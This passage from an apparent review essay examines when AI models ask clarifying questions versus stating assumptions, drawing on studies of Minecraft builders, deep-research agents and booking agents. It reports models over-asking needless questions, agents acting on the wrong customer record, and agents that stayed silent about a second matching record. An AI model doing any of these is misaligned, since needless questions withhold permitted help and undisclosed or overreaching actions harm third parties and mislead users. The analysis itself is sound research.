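- It works out correctly what the user means and then asks for confirmation instead of answering.
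- It settles one detail at a time and returns to those it has already settled.
- It asks the same thing in new words, for instance which column belongs on which axis of a chart.

The irrelevant questions often had an obvious answer or concerned something the user had already decided. Models asked whether to add up, average or count when the request implied one of these, offered filters nobody had mentioned, and questioned the chart type the user had requested. When the facts of a question were unclear, they sometimes asked about the format of the answer.

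When models assumed wrongly, they mostly chose what was famous or typical. They chose the United States over Britain and the film over the radio version, and answered a question about a second win as if it were about the first. Some of these failures have little to do with ambiguity. When a request says "as of 2017" and the model ignores it, the model only has to read the request properly, without asking a question or stating an assumption.

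Several DisPO rules cover when the model should assume. Once the user has narrowed a subject down, the model should use its judgment about the rest. It should follow well-established conventions without asking, and ask only if the choice would meaningfully change the result. It should also put all its questions in one message. This matters more as requests leave out more details, because the model makes more wrong assumptions as more details are missing, while one message can ask about all of them.

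### People who build first and check afterwards

People often handle ambiguity in conversation by acting first. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studies 100 dialogues from a building task in Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but can't touch any blocks. The other, the builder, has to put the structure together from the architect's instructions.

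The researchers found 40 phrases, such as "this" or "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing. Builders almost never asked about them. Instead, they placed the blocks and often then asked something such as "like that?" The dialogues contain 218 of these confirmation questions and 182 clarifying questions. The clarifying questions were mostly about details the instructions left out. For example, when an architect asked for two more blocks, the builder replied, "what color blocks?"

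This behavior makes sense in Minecraft, where a builder can remove a block in a second and the architect is watching, so r is low and a mistake rarely goes unnoticed. Many of the ambiguous phrases also occurred in remarks such as "that's perfect", where it didn't matter exactly what "that" referred to.

Building before asking sometimes led to mistakes. In one dialogue, the architect referred to "the previous one" and the builder chose the wrong block, had to correct the structure, and then asked, "like that?" In another, the builder misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to revise the structure extensively. At the same points, a language model asked which meaning the architect intended.

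The models asked more often about ambiguous references in general, though still not often. The human builders questioned none of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, while Llama 3.3 70B, the model that asked most often, asked a relevant question about five. But the models' instructions required them to include a question if anything was potentially unclear, and the human builders had no such instruction. Madge and colleagues also didn't test whether the models' questions would have saved any work.

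A human builder's "like that?" differs from the confirmation-seeking in Dutta and colleagues' catalogue mainly in its timing. A model that asks "Is this what you mean?" before doing anything makes the user wait for an answer. The builder asks after doing the work, so the architect can inspect it and reply with just the next instruction.

### If the user misses the assumption

An architect can see a misplaced block, but a user may not notice a sentence about the tax year at the top of a long answer. Let v be the chance that the user notices a wrong assumption. If the user misses it, the model has in effect given a wrong answer, which costs L as before. Asking is then better when

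(1 − p) × [v × r + (1 − v) × (1 + L)] > c.

If nobody ever notices, v is 0, and this becomes the earlier rule for models that lose points for errors. The table shows how often users have to notice a mistake for proceeding to be at least as good as asking, with r = 0.1 and c = 0.05:

| Chance that the assumption is right | Wrong answer costs nothing extra (L = 0) | Wrong answer costs 1 (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
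| 0.70 | 93% | 96% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 79% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 53% |

This objection is strong when the model has serious doubts. If it is only 70% sure of its assumption, proceeding is worse than asking when even one user in ten misses the mistake. But the model may as well proceed, even if nobody reads the assumption, when it is 95% sure and a wrong answer does no extra harm.

In many tasks, users will notice that the model assumed the wrong thing even if they didn't read the stated assumption. Someone who wanted a formal email can tell at once that the draft is too casual. The risk is greater when the result looks plausible under either reading, such as a total calculated from the wrong year's figures. In those cases, the model should put the assumption next to the number it affects, or ask.

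### Long reports on the wrong question

A deep research agent wastes an especially large amount of work when it misreads a request, because it searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how three such agents handle incomplete requests.

They first collected conversations in which three junior researchers had to rephrase a question to get a satisfactory report. In 176 of these, the final version of the question added something, most often a limit on scope, such as a period or population (45%), or a precise technical term (37%). They then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and ran the agents on the original and edited versions.

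A classifier sorted the responses into three groups. In "ask", the agent asks the user for clarification instead of answering. In "assume", it recognizes the gap, states an assumption and writes the report. In "unaware", it shows no sign of having noticed. The classifier agreed closely with people on a sample of 192 responses. These are the shares when the request had lost every important detail, with "unaware" making up the rest:

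| Agent | ResearchQA: ask | ResearchQA: assume | ScholarQA-Bench: ask | ScholarQA-Bench: assume | DeepResearch Bench: ask | DeepResearch Bench: assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 12.9% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 32.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% |

In most cases, the agents wrote their reports without mentioning that anything was missing. Only GPT-5.4 asked with any regularity. It asked in 13 to 18% of cases when every detail was missing, but in at most about 2% when the request lacked only its scope or the user's preferences.

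The reports' scores for covering what the original question asked for fell by 26 to 65% when every detail was missing. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since no agent could have guessed everything that the researchers removed. But the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

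Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than "unaware" ones in three of the four kinds of incomplete request. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed the gap mainly when it was large and any guess was likely to be wrong. This seems right, so the comparison can't show that stating assumptions does harm. The test also ended with the report, so it left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. A fair test would give users the same report with and without the stated assumption and measure how long they took to get what they wanted.

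The objection that long answers waste time is still valid. If the user's loss from a wrong report is half the value of a right one, r is 0.5, and at c = 0.05 an agent should ask whenever its doubt exceeds 10%. The doubt was surely greater than that for requests that specified no scope, terms or preferences, so these agents asked far too rarely.

An agent could lower r by stating its assumption before the search instead of in the finished report, so the user could stop it in the first minute if the assumption is wrong. The agent could also watch for signs that the request is missing information as it works. When requests were incomplete, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the user's request, and more came from neither the request nor anything the agents had read. Wen and colleagues propose using this shift as a warning that the agent may need to ask.

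### Actions that call for a question at any odds

The formula allows an agent to risk an irreversible mistake if the chance is small enough. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard that doesn't depend on the odds. An agent that cancels the reservation of "Sophia Silva", for instance, relies on the claim that only one reservation fits that name. It may act on such a claim only if what it has seen shows the claim is true, the user has settled the matter, or it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

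The last condition permits a stated assumption only for reversible actions. The standard also doesn't always require a question, because the agent can often settle a claim by checking the records.

Ignoring the odds makes sense here because a model's estimate of its own doubt can be unreliable, as the failed value-of-information gate showed. The harm may also fall on someone else, in this case another Sophia Silva, who gains nothing from the time the agent saves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues cite a similar principle in American agency law, under which people who act for others ordinarily have no authority to proceed when they should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations.

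In tests of 36 older models on tasks where two records matched the request, the models acted without asking in 20% of runs when the search listed both records, and in 54% when it showed one and only reported that there were two. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never did so in either case, because they looked up the second record first. But when the search returned one record and gave no sign of another, they acted without asking in 93 to 100% of runs, as nearly anyone would.

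One small experiment gave 13 of the older models a tool for undoing the action, so they could state an assumption while the user could still reverse it. Models that had previously held back acted more often, but 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs. Making mistakes reversible therefore led mostly to silent guesses, and a rule or a reward for disclosure would have helped.

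The strict standard can also lead to over-asking. If a search tool never shows more than one match, the agent can't rule out a second one and has to ask every time. Suppose one name in a thousand has a duplicate, and the agent then picks the wrong record half the time. At c = 0.05, a question is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least 100 times as bad as a success is good. That may be true of deleting a stranger's medical file, but probably not of canceling a restaurant booking. A general instruction to do only what the user's words authorize cut the older models' actions from 54% to 9% when the search reported a second record, but it also made most of them act much less often when there was only one.

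A better tool can remove the dilemma. In a simulated shop, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the search returned the wrong customer first, older models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the tool require the customer's street before returning any account, so it can't return the wrong one if the user is truthful. The agent had to ask one easy question, and it completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when there was only one customer.

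### Training a model to state its assumptions

None of the training rewards described so far gives a model credit for stating an assumption. Even Berant and colleagues' reward, which lets a model list several answers, doesn't give it credit for telling the user which interpretation an answer relies on.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also don't reward answering under a stated assumption. They hide up to 15 details of an image description, and the model questions a simulated user before writing its own version. Its reward is the share of the hidden details that its version contains. A detail the model guesses correctly counts as much as one it learns from the user, and a wrong guess carries no extra penalty. The user doesn't see the description before the model submits it, so the user can't correct an assumption.

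In this task, asking first is better than assuming. Without questions, the untrained model recovered only 15% of the hidden details, so most of its assumptions would have been wrong. With one question per hidden detail, it recovered 28%, and training raised this to 78%. Training didn't improve the model's results when it couldn't ask, which shows that the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. In a study with 76 people, the trained model also helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

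Rewarding a model for the whole conversation can indirectly encourage it to state its assumptions. Under CollabLLM's reward, for example, a model could state an assumption, receive a correction and still produce a good document within the simulated turns. But a simulated user reads every word and notices a wrong assumption just as easily when the model leaves it unstated, so the model gains little by stating it.

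A designer could change this by making the simulated user overlook silent assumptions more often than stated ones, and by penalizing the model for any mistake that goes uncorrected. The reward would also need a small penalty for each stated assumption. Otherwise, the model could reduce its penalties by adding a dozen assumptions to every answer, which would give the user as much to check as a dozen questions.
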